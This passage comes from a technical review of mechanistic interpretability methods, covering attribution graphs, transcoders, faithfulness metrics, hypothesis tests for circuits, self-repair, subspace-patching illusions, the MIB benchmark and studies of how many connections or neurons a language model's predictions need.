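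The model also uses the feature for 6 and 9 in text that doesn't look like an arithmetic problem. The feature was active when the model predicted the year 1995 (1959 + 36) in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and even in these cases their graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The cases therefore show that such mechanisms exist, but not how much of the model's behaviour works this way.

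The simplified diagrams also omit routine but necessary features, such as those that indicate a prompt is about mathematics. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues did not test whether the diagrams were sufficient to produce the behaviour, so there is no faithfulness score to compare with the 0.21 for Marks and colleagues' small circuit.

A graph built with fixed attention patterns does not explain those patterns. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally", but does not show why the model attended to it. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled this gap by breaking each head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens. They found that the relevant heads attended to tokens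 with a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed this feature from those heads' input at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on less than half as many, which suggests that other heads were compensating. Kamath and colleagues also replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream. The drawback is that the effects passing through MLP layers were no longer linear and might apply only to the prompt in question.

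Graphs normally show only active features, so they miss cases where a behaviour depends on a feature staying off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default when it receives a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher must know why the "can't answer" features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about the made-up "Michael Batkin", but this method requires some idea of what to compare.

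### Does the substitute work like the original?

Attribution graphs describe a substitute network, which may produce the same outputs as the original model through different mechanisms. Step 3 makes the substitute's output match the original's on the chosen prompt, however poor the transcoder is, so the match isn't evidence that the mechanisms are the same.

Without error nodes, the replacement model matches the original much less closely. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7% with 235 active features. When the transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The test excluded the easiest predictions by using only prompts that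 the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a match of 59% for GPT-2 small.

Error nodes make up the shortfall, but nobody can interpret them or trace them further back. When the 18-layer model completed one prompt with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens, and the other 39% started at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% traced back to the tokens. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a garbled request for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal.

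The best reply to this objection is that researchers intervene on the original model. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features made Claude say "Sacramento", and Lindsey and colleagues had labelled and grouped the features before they measured the effects. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how later features changed. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order.

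These tests are weaker evidence than they seem. When the researchers held attention fixed, changing one feature was almost certain to have the predicted direct effect on the next, because the graph and the experiment used the same weights. The informative results are the effects further along the chain, especially on the model's answer. The researchers also often had to push features well beyond their normal range. For example, making the model give synonyms instead of antonyms took six times the usual activation. They usually chose the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect.

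A more demanding test makes the same change in both networks and compares how their activations respond. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew substantially from layer to layer. A graph can therefore be right about the main steps but unreliable about a long chain of individual features.

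High faithfulness would not settle the question either, because it measures only the output. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, built feature circuits with an average faithfulness of 94.1% for an image classifier. When they ablated a circuit's nodes in one layer, its later nodes lost an average of 54.5% of their activation, compared with 35.6% for randomly chosen circuits. Much of the later nodes' activation must therefore have come from outside the circuit's earlier nodes.

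### When a feature is too narrow

Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error could divide the computation badly. One way is feature splitting, in which several narrow features take the place of one general feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders generally had narrower features, so reducing the reconstruction error by enlarging the transcoder can make feature splitting worse.

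In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some cases that more specific features cover. A feature for US cities might fire on every US city except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents New York as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "US city" and one for everything specific to New York. Using a feature for each direction takes 1 + 1 = 2 units of activation. A single feature pointing along their sum gives the same reconstruction with $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ units. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the "US city" feature stays off for New York, even if the original model uses the general direction there.

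Feature splitting and absorption make it harder to tell whether a mechanism recurs. Two prompts may activate different features even though the original model handles them the same way. Grouping features into supernodes can hide the difference, but the person who groups them then decides what counts as the same mechanism.

### One prompt or all of them

A graph for one prompt can show that a feature matters on that prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature. One prompt cannot show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

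Goodfire's experiment shows that features chosen from a single prompt can be misleading. When GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", it favours years after 11. Earlier researchers had used many such prompts to choose neurons, and found that these neurons made later years more likely and earlier years less likely, whatever the starting year. Goodfire chose features from the graph for 1711 alone and tested them on other starting years. One feature promoted years above about 15 almost regardless of the starting year. Another had an effect only when the war started between 1706 and 1714. Both look like "greater than" features on the original prompt, but neither compares two years in general.

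A feature can be active on several prompts but matter more on some than on others. Lindsey and colleagues compared graphs for prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

To get a circuit that holds for every prompt, one could ignore activations and read only the virtual weights between features. Most of these are hard to interpret, partly because many are interference weights. Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter them by how often the features fire together. If $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, the filtered weight is

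$$V_{ij} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large amount of text. Two features that never fire together get a weight of zero, however large $V_{ij}$ is. This made many more of the strongest connections interpretable. But it also promoted some extremely small weights between features that often fire together, and it misses inhibition, since a feature that reliably switches another off will rarely be active alongside it.

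Restricting the task to adding two numbers below 100 worked better. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible problems, and most of the connections between those features made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed into features for answers ending in 5. This is a circuit for a whole task, though it covers only direct connections through the residual stream, not those through attention heads.

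In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for recurring groups of features instead of complete circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, they linked SAE features in neighbouring layers whose activations rose and fell together across a prompt, and discarded features that fire on too many kinds of text. The main group for China was identical whether the prompt asked for the country's capital or its currency. Suppressing one country's group and boosting another's made the model answer for the second country 96% of the time, even when the question was worded differently.

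The same method worked less well on other tasks. Swapping one English word for another in translation questions succeeded 75% of the time, and swapping verbs in questions about synonyms, past tenses and similar properties succeeded 48% of the time. Changing which property of a verb the model gave succeeded only 23% of the time, and never when the target was a synonym, an antonym or the past tense. For the verb tasks, Deng and colleagues got the best results with a separate group for each combination of verb and property, so those groups were not reusable in the way the group for China was.

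## Tests of whether a discovered circuit is real and unique

The evidence for nearly every circuit so far comes from interventions, in which researchers replace some activations and measure how the output changes. A circuit can do well on such a test and still describe the model incorrectly. Since 2023, researchers have documented six ways this can happen, including scores that depend on the method and good scores that are weaker evidence than they seem.

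### Small changes of method move the score

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the name task recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit on the same task in different ways. The original test replaced the outputs of whole heads outside the circuit with averages. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, which matches the circuit diagram more closely, the median score rose well above 100%. Patching in activations from other prompts and ignoring the circuit's specified token positions each lowered the score. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

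A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Averaging first gives 1.5 / 2.25, or 67%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and dividing first gives their circuit a substantially higher score. It also shows that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, a few of which scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

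Some of this variation is legitimate, because different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr, which compiles a known program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One program computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads needs each token's position, which it gets through a connection from the input. Positions are the same in every text, so patching the connection with its value from another text changes nothing and makes it look unnecessary, while zeroing the connection removes the positions and makes it look essential.

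Earlier researchers graded three circuit-finding algorithms against the circuit that is correct under zero ablation, although the algorithms themselves used patching, and all three fell short. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections and graded all three against the circuit that is correct under patching, which all three recovered perfectly. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the ablation is stated. However, a difference in ablation does not explain the effect of the order of averaging, or why the name circuit's score rises with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

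### Known circuits against formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
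- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

The tests covered six circuits, two compiled with Tracr and four that people had found by hand. Of those four, the name and "greater than" circuits come from GPT-2 small, and the other two come from toy transformers. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, and the last circuit fills in variable names in Python documentation.

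| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Name task | fail | fail | fail |
| "Greater than" | fail | fail | fail |

Passing either of the first two tests only means that Shi and colleagues found no evidence of a problem, and they did not measure how often the tests would miss a real one. The failures are more informative. About half the connections in the "greater than" circuit, and about a fifth of those in the name circuit, could be removed without any loss of faithfulness, so the name circuit is too large as well as incomplete.

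The name and "greater than" circuits were significantly more faithful than random subnetworks with 90% of the model's connections. But even a subnetwork that large can fail because it lacks one essential connection. If each connection has a 90% chance of inclusion, the subnetwork contains all of a given set of 50 only about 0.5% of the time. So the result shows that these circuits contain connections that matter, but not whether a different circuit of the same size would do as well.

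In all four cases, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. Under patching, however, removing the name or "greater than" circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, which makes it hard to say what the damage measures. This did not happen under zero ablation.

### One network, many explanations

Exclusive or (XOR) outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps, and an explanation of the network should specify which one it uses.

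In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They checked every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that gave the right answers on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to label its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a candidate, they replaced those neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

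The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Language models are much larger than these networks, which would suggest more explanations, but they also learn far more tasks, which would suggest fewer. These results therefore don't settle how many explanations to expect in a language model.

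The raw circuit counts exaggerate the disagreement, because a perfect circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a second circuit. The search also required only that a circuit work alone, so two redundant routes would each qualify, although a completeness test would reject both. The two algorithms that passed the intervention test in the same network are harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the output. But saying that a behaviour runs through one particular circuit claims more than the ability to predict or control it.

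### Other parts compensate

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout had produced them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Models can therefore develop backups without dropout, though it may still contribute to them in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the top token's logit, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because later layers lose an input they may need.

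When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer contributed more to the top token's logit, and some late MLP layers, which normally reduce that logit, reduced it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ranking components by the effect of removing each one would therefore badly underrate those middle layers.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair when single attention heads were ablated on ordinary text, in several model families. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied widely, even for the same head. It might be negligible on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another, so no fixed correction factor would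 make the ablation scores accurate.

Some of this "repair", possibly 30%, needs no backup at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by less and everything left in the stream counts for more. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after, then for a head in the last layer with nothing downstream of it

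$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the correct logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head rescales the remaining logit by a ratio of 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution, even though no other component has taken over its function.

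Layers also counteract each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The second layer's opposition is a response to the first layer's contribution, since it strengthened when Patrawala and colleagues doubled that contribution and weakened when they reduced it. Ablating a layer therefore also removes some of the cancellation that would have followed, so the measured effect is smaller than the layer's contribution.

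The cancellation was selective, with some directions almost completely reversed and others reinforced. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this explanation. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, which is a problem because researchers have tested so many of the field's methods on that model.

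### An effect through an unused pathway

Compensation hides parts that matter. Patching a chosen direction within a component, instead of the whole component, can also make a part look important when the model does not normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses simple geometry to explain how this happens.

Suppose an MLP layer has two neurons, and later layers read only the second. On prompt A the activations are (1, 0), and on prompt B they are (−1, 0). The first neuron distinguishes the prompts but affects nothing. The second could change the output but is silent on both. Now patch from A into B along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activations' projections on $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patched activation is

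$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second neuron is now on and the output changes, so the diagonal direction seems to carry the difference between the prompts. But patching the entire layer gives (1, 0), which leaves the output unchanged.

This illusion can arise in real MLP layers because many directions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer writing to a stream of 768 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,304 such independent directions. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the illusion on the name task using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it has a desired effect on the output. DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They also used DAS to find a direction that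 does encode the position, and confirmed it with separate experiments on how the model uses it. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion than MLP activations.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because intuitive and desirable explanations also meet the definition. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that explanations from DAS still allow researchers to predict and manipulate the model.

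The first objection has some merit. In the example, patching along the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, sets the second neuron to −1 instead of 1. One could say that both diagonals carry the information and that their effects normally cancel, since models do contain components that work against each other. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair. The last point in the reply concerns a different question. A direction that reliably changes the output is useful for control whether or not the model uses it, but only a direction the model uses can be part of how it normally produces the behaviour.

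### Readable features from random weights

A further problem for circuits built from learned features is that the features may look meaningful for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. Researchers often score features automatically. One language model describes a feature from examples of text that activate it, and the score measures how well that description predicts the feature's activity on other text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. The scores did not distinguish the resulting features from those of a trained transformer, even though a transformer with random weights can do nothing useful.

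This is probably because even a random network gives each token its own vector and carries it forward in scrambled form. A sparse autoencoder can recover a feature for "this token is *Paris*" from the scrambled vector, and that description will predict the feature's activity well. High scores are therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects learned computation. This criticism doesn't apply to the interventions on Claude's "Texas" features, because a random network has not learned any state capitals to swap.

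A standard check on whether two models have learned the same features can mislead in a similar way. McCann compared copies of Pythia-70M trained from different random starting points. About 98% of features had a match in the other copy when compared by decoder direction, but an autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed the other's activations worse than a constant guess would. Rotating the activations with a single matrix fixed this almost completely. It is puzzling that the directions matched if the copies differ by a large rotation, so the matching score may be too lenient.

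### How the methods rank

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (*MIB*) puts circuit-finding methods through the same test. Each method proposes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the connections, the method's error is

$$\int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert \, dk$$

A perfect score is 0. A circuit that outperforms the model loses points just as one that falls short does. This is a selection of the results:

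| Method | Name task, GPT-2 small | Name task, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Same, with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Same, choosing whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
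| Learned mask over connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients does best on average. Surprisingly, measuring each connection's effect exactly does worse on Qwen than estimating it. The slow exact method used fewer examples, and it tests connections one at a time, so it can misjudge their combined effect. Arora and colleagues report that RelP, a newer method, is the best attribution method on the benchmark.

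McCann found that the estimates that need less compute can be unreliable. In Pythia-70M, attribution patching's predictions of the effect of ablating each layer had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects, compared with 0.98 for integrated gradients. Attribution patching probably did so much worse here than on the benchmark because McCann used it to predict changes in the training loss. Training drives the gradient of the loss towards zero, but not the gradient of a logit difference.

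The benchmark's errors also give some evidence of how distributed a behaviour is. If every connection contributed equally, faithfulness would rise in proportion to circuit size, and even a perfect method would have an error of 0.5. The best error for Llama 3.1 8B is 0.01 on the name task and 0.18 on the hard science questions. The score alone can't show whether the methods are worse at finding circuits for harder tasks or those tasks need more of the network.

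A second part of the benchmark tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the position of the right answer in a list. DAS did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw coordinates of the same vectors. The scoring checks only whether an intervention changes the output as predicted, a kind of evidence that Makelov and colleagues distrust. However, most of these tests use the residual stream, where they consider such evidence less likely to mislead.

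### What a convincing claim would need

Researchers should fix the ablation, the metric and the pass mark before they look for a circuit. McCann did this with four numerical thresholds for the small bracket-matching transformer. The model missed one, with an error 1.74 times the limit. It passed the others, but McCann acknowledges that those passes were guaranteed by construction, so a pass mark is only worth setting for a test that the circuit could fail. Beyond that, a claim that a behaviour runs through a particular circuit needs four kinds of evidence:

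- Held-out inputs. The circuit should work on prompts that played no part in finding it, preferably with new sentence structures as well as new words. The results should include the spread across prompts, since a good average can conceal many failures.
- A random baseline. The circuit should beat random circuits of its own size, and learned features should beat those from a network with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes random baselines its test of whether autoencoders are useful.
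- Joint ablations. Researchers should remove the circuit's parts together and in different combinations, along with any suspected backups.
- Silence when the behaviour is absent. The circuit should be inactive on inputs that do not call for the behaviour, and removing it there should leave the output alone.

Faithfulness and completeness tests cannot provide the last kind of evidence, because both use only inputs that show the behaviour. The best inputs for it are near misses, which for subject-verb agreement would be sentences that contain a plural subject but whose next word is not a verb. A circuit that stays active on these sentences may still cause agreement, just as the 28 addition neurons in Llama also work on dates, but its activity would not show that the model was choosing a verb.

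## How much of a network an ordinary prediction needs

Language models mostly predict the next token of ordinary text, and the usual tests for circuits are poorly suited to this. A sentence from an encyclopedia comes with no matching sentence, different in one word, for researchers to patch from, and no single wrong answer to score against the right one. They can still measure how much of the network they can switch off before the prediction changes. Two 2026 papers from nearly the same team in Barcelona did this and reached almost opposite conclusions. In January, *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) concluded that computation in language models is generally dense. In May, *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) reported that a thousandth of a model's connections is enough to recover its most likely next token.

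### Cutting a model down to a trace

Both papers treat the model as a graph. Each node is one token's residual stream at one depth, and each edge carries a vector into a node. A residual edge carries the existing stream forward, an MLP edge carries the whole output of one MLP layer, and an attention edge carries what one head moves from one token to another. For a 100-token input to a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the graph has 5,022,103 edges, and more than 99% of them are attention edges.

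A trace is a set of edges connected to the final output. To test one, the researchers set every other edge to zero and compare the resulting prediction $\hat{P}$ with the full model's prediction $P$, using the total variation distance:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v \lvert P(v) - \hat{P}(v) \rvert$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so this distance, unlike a logit difference, depends on every token's probability. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the trace gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the distance is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2.

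Patching millions of edges one at a time would take far too long, so both papers rank edges by size. An edge's size is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the vector it carries. The two papers use this measure differently.

The January search applies one threshold, $\tau$, to the whole network:

1. Start at the final token's stream after the last layer.
2. Keep every incoming edge whose size is at least $\tau$.
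3. Move to the nodes where those edges begin, and repeat.

A lower threshold gives a larger trace. Kervadec and colleagues ran this search at 15 thresholds on 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, using 5,000 passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. As the share of edges kept rose, the error fell roughly in proportion, with no sudden drop. In OLMo2-7B, a trace with about 30% of the edges recovered no more than the top 20% of the probability mass (the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 20%), which is often just one token.

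The May search scores each edge by its share of everything that enters the same node:

$$\mathcal{I}(e) = \frac{\lVert v_e \rVert_1}{\sum_{e'} \lVert v_{e'} \rVert_1}$$

It then builds the trace one edge at a time:

1. Start at the same final node and list its incoming edges.
2. Add the highest-scoring edge on the list to the trace.
3. If that edge leads back to a new node, put the new node's incoming edges on the list.
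4. Repeat until the trace reaches a chosen size.

This time Kervadec and colleagues tested ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, at 26 trace sizes. Traces with less than 0.01% of the edges recovered very little. About 0.1% recovered the most likely token, and about 1% recovered the top 40–60% of the probability mass. Beyond that, each equal increase in recovered probability multiplied the number of edges needed by roughly the same factor, so recovering the last details of the prediction took a large part of the network. The edges were also necessary. When the researchers zeroed a trace's MLP and attention edges and kept everything else, the prediction collapsed soon after the traces grew beyond 0.01% of the graph.

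### Why the search rule matters so much

One search needed 30% of the edges and the other needed 0.1% to recover about the same thing, a 300-fold difference. The choice of models can't explain this gap, since both studies included OLMo2-7B. The May passages were twice as long, at about 40 words, and doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of attention edges. A trace with the same number of edges would then make up about a quarter as large a share of the total, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

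The likely explanation is that the residual stream grows as it passes through the layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this in Llama 3.1 70B. The stream grew rapidly with depth while the outputs of the attention and MLP layers grew more slowly, so each layer in the second half changed the stream by a smaller proportion. Every layer rescales the stream before reading it, so an update's size relative to the stream matters more than its absolute size. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) similarly argues that, in training, later layers have to produce ever larger updates to have much effect.

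A small example shows what this does to the two searches. Suppose two heads write to the stream at an early layer and two at a late one:

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the existing stream | 10 | 200 |
| Sizes of the two updates | 6 and 4 | 12 and 8 |
| Share of everything entering the node | 30% and 20% | 5.5% and 3.6% |

A global threshold of 7 keeps both late updates and drops both early ones, although the early ones change their stream proportionally far more. Lowering the threshold to 4 includes them, but it also admits every other late edge larger than 4, and a real model may have a great many of those. Scoring by share ranks the early updates first. The traces fit this explanation. In Qwen3-14B, layers in the first half supplied about 80% of the edges in a 0.1% trace, and later layers supplied more and more as the trace grew. But the May paper neither cites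 the January one nor tests a global threshold, so nobody has confirmed the explanation directly.

Where the two results conflict, the May result should take precedence, because a small trace that reproduces a prediction proves that a subnetwork of that size is enough, even if another search failed to find one. Kervadec and colleagues had warned in January that a better method might find lower density. A better search might also shorten the slow phase beyond 1%.

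Both studies also used zero ablation, so a trace that contains everything the prediction needs may still fail because the zeros disrupted it. In May the researchers tried a less disruptive version for attention, which shifts the missing edges' weight to the remaining ones, and got consistent results.

Independent evidence supports the idea that late layers mostly refine a prediction. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B one at a time while it read maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half hardly affected predictions for later tokens, but it did affect the prediction for the current one. The late layers also depended little on one another. They seem to make many separate adjustments to the current prediction, which is consistent with a long, dense refinement phase.

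### What a thousandth of the edges contains

The 0.1% figure makes the computation sound smaller than it is, because nearly all the edges are attention edges and most of those carry very little. For a 50-token sentence, which is closer to the length of the test passages, the same counting method gives the 32-layer model's graph about 1.27 million edges, of which only 1,551 are MLP edges. A 0.1% trace therefore has about 1,270 edges. In Qwen3-14B, about a fifth of the edges in a trace of this size were MLP edges. The same proportion here would give roughly 250, or a sixth of all the MLP edges in the graph, and each one represents a whole layer of neurons. An ordinary prediction looks much less sparse when counted in neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its loss within 2.9% of normal.

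The small traces also overlap a lot. Kervadec and colleagues compared the 0.1% traces of two random passages and found that about half of the heads, MLP layers and residual connections that appeared in either trace appeared in both, far more than chance would give. This is good evidence that the same parts recur, but parts that a model uses for random Wikipedia sentences cannot distinguish one behaviour from another. The neurons inside those layers may do more specific work, which a graph of whole layers cannot show.

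Despite their different searches, the two papers agree that some predictions need more of the network than others. Passages that needed large traces in one model tended to need them in others, with an average correlation of 0.48 in the January paper and 0.52 in the May paper. Rare words needed larger traces than common ones. Predictions also tended to need larger traces when the model was less certain, but this link was weak, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.37. One of the densest cases in the January paper was a passage about the history of mathematics in economics that stopped after the word "Then", where almost anything could follow. The tasks that researchers choose for circuit work usually have one clear answer, so they probably come from the sparse end of the range.

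### Searching for groups of neurons that recur

Shilov and colleagues approached ordinary text from the other direction, with the search for recurring groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that turned up the six neurons for words after "an". They call these groups communities, and their search starts with a score for each neuron at the last token of a prompt:

$$a = \left| h \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right|$$

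Here $h$ is the neuron's activation and $\hat{y}$ is the model's most likely next token. A neuron scores highly if it is strongly active and a small change in its activation would change the probability of that token. As a check, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 on addition problems included 17 of the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found by a slower method.

The researchers kept the top five neurons in each layer and linked neurons that appeared together on many of the ten million prompts. Neurons that often make the top five will often coincide by chance, so the strength of each link is a z-score, which measures how far the overlap exceeds chance. If two neurons each make the top five on 1% of the prompts, they would coincide by chance on about 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they actually coincide on 2,000, the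 excess is 1,000 and the z-score is about 32.

Shilov and colleagues next split this graph into communities with the Leiden algorithm, which *From Louvain to Leiden* (2018) introduced. The algorithm's resolution setting is a density threshold. Links within a community should be at least that dense, and links between communities should be less dense. A high resolution gives many small communities. No single resolution suited every mechanism, so they pooled the results from six.

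To count as an explanation of a prompt, a community had to pass three tests in the same set of layers. Each test measures the KL divergence between the model's normal prediction and its prediction after an ablation:

- Zeroing the community must change the prediction, with a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Zeroing all the other MLP neurons in those layers must leave it nearly unchanged, with a divergence of at most 0.2.
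- Zeroing all the MLP neurons in those layers, community included, must change it, again by at least 0.7.

The last two tests leave intact a few neurons that rank highly on more than 20% of prompts. Without the third test, almost any group would look sufficient in a layer that didn't matter for the prompt, because zeroing the entire layer would do no harm.

On about 8.9 million held-out prompts, these tests gave coverage of 10.3% for at least one layer, 8.7% for at least four and 3.3% for at least twelve. Communities limited to 16 neurons instead of 128 still explained one layer on 6.7% of prompts. The comparison with shuffled groups comes from a smaller trial, in which the real communities covered 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.9%. Some shuffled groups probably pass because a few neurons matter so much in their own layer that any group containing one of them passes.

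"Explained" has a limited meaning here because the tests leave every attention head running, along with every MLP layer outside the chosen set. For most of the 10.3%, a small group accounts for what a few layers contribute to the prediction, and the rest of the computation remains unknown.

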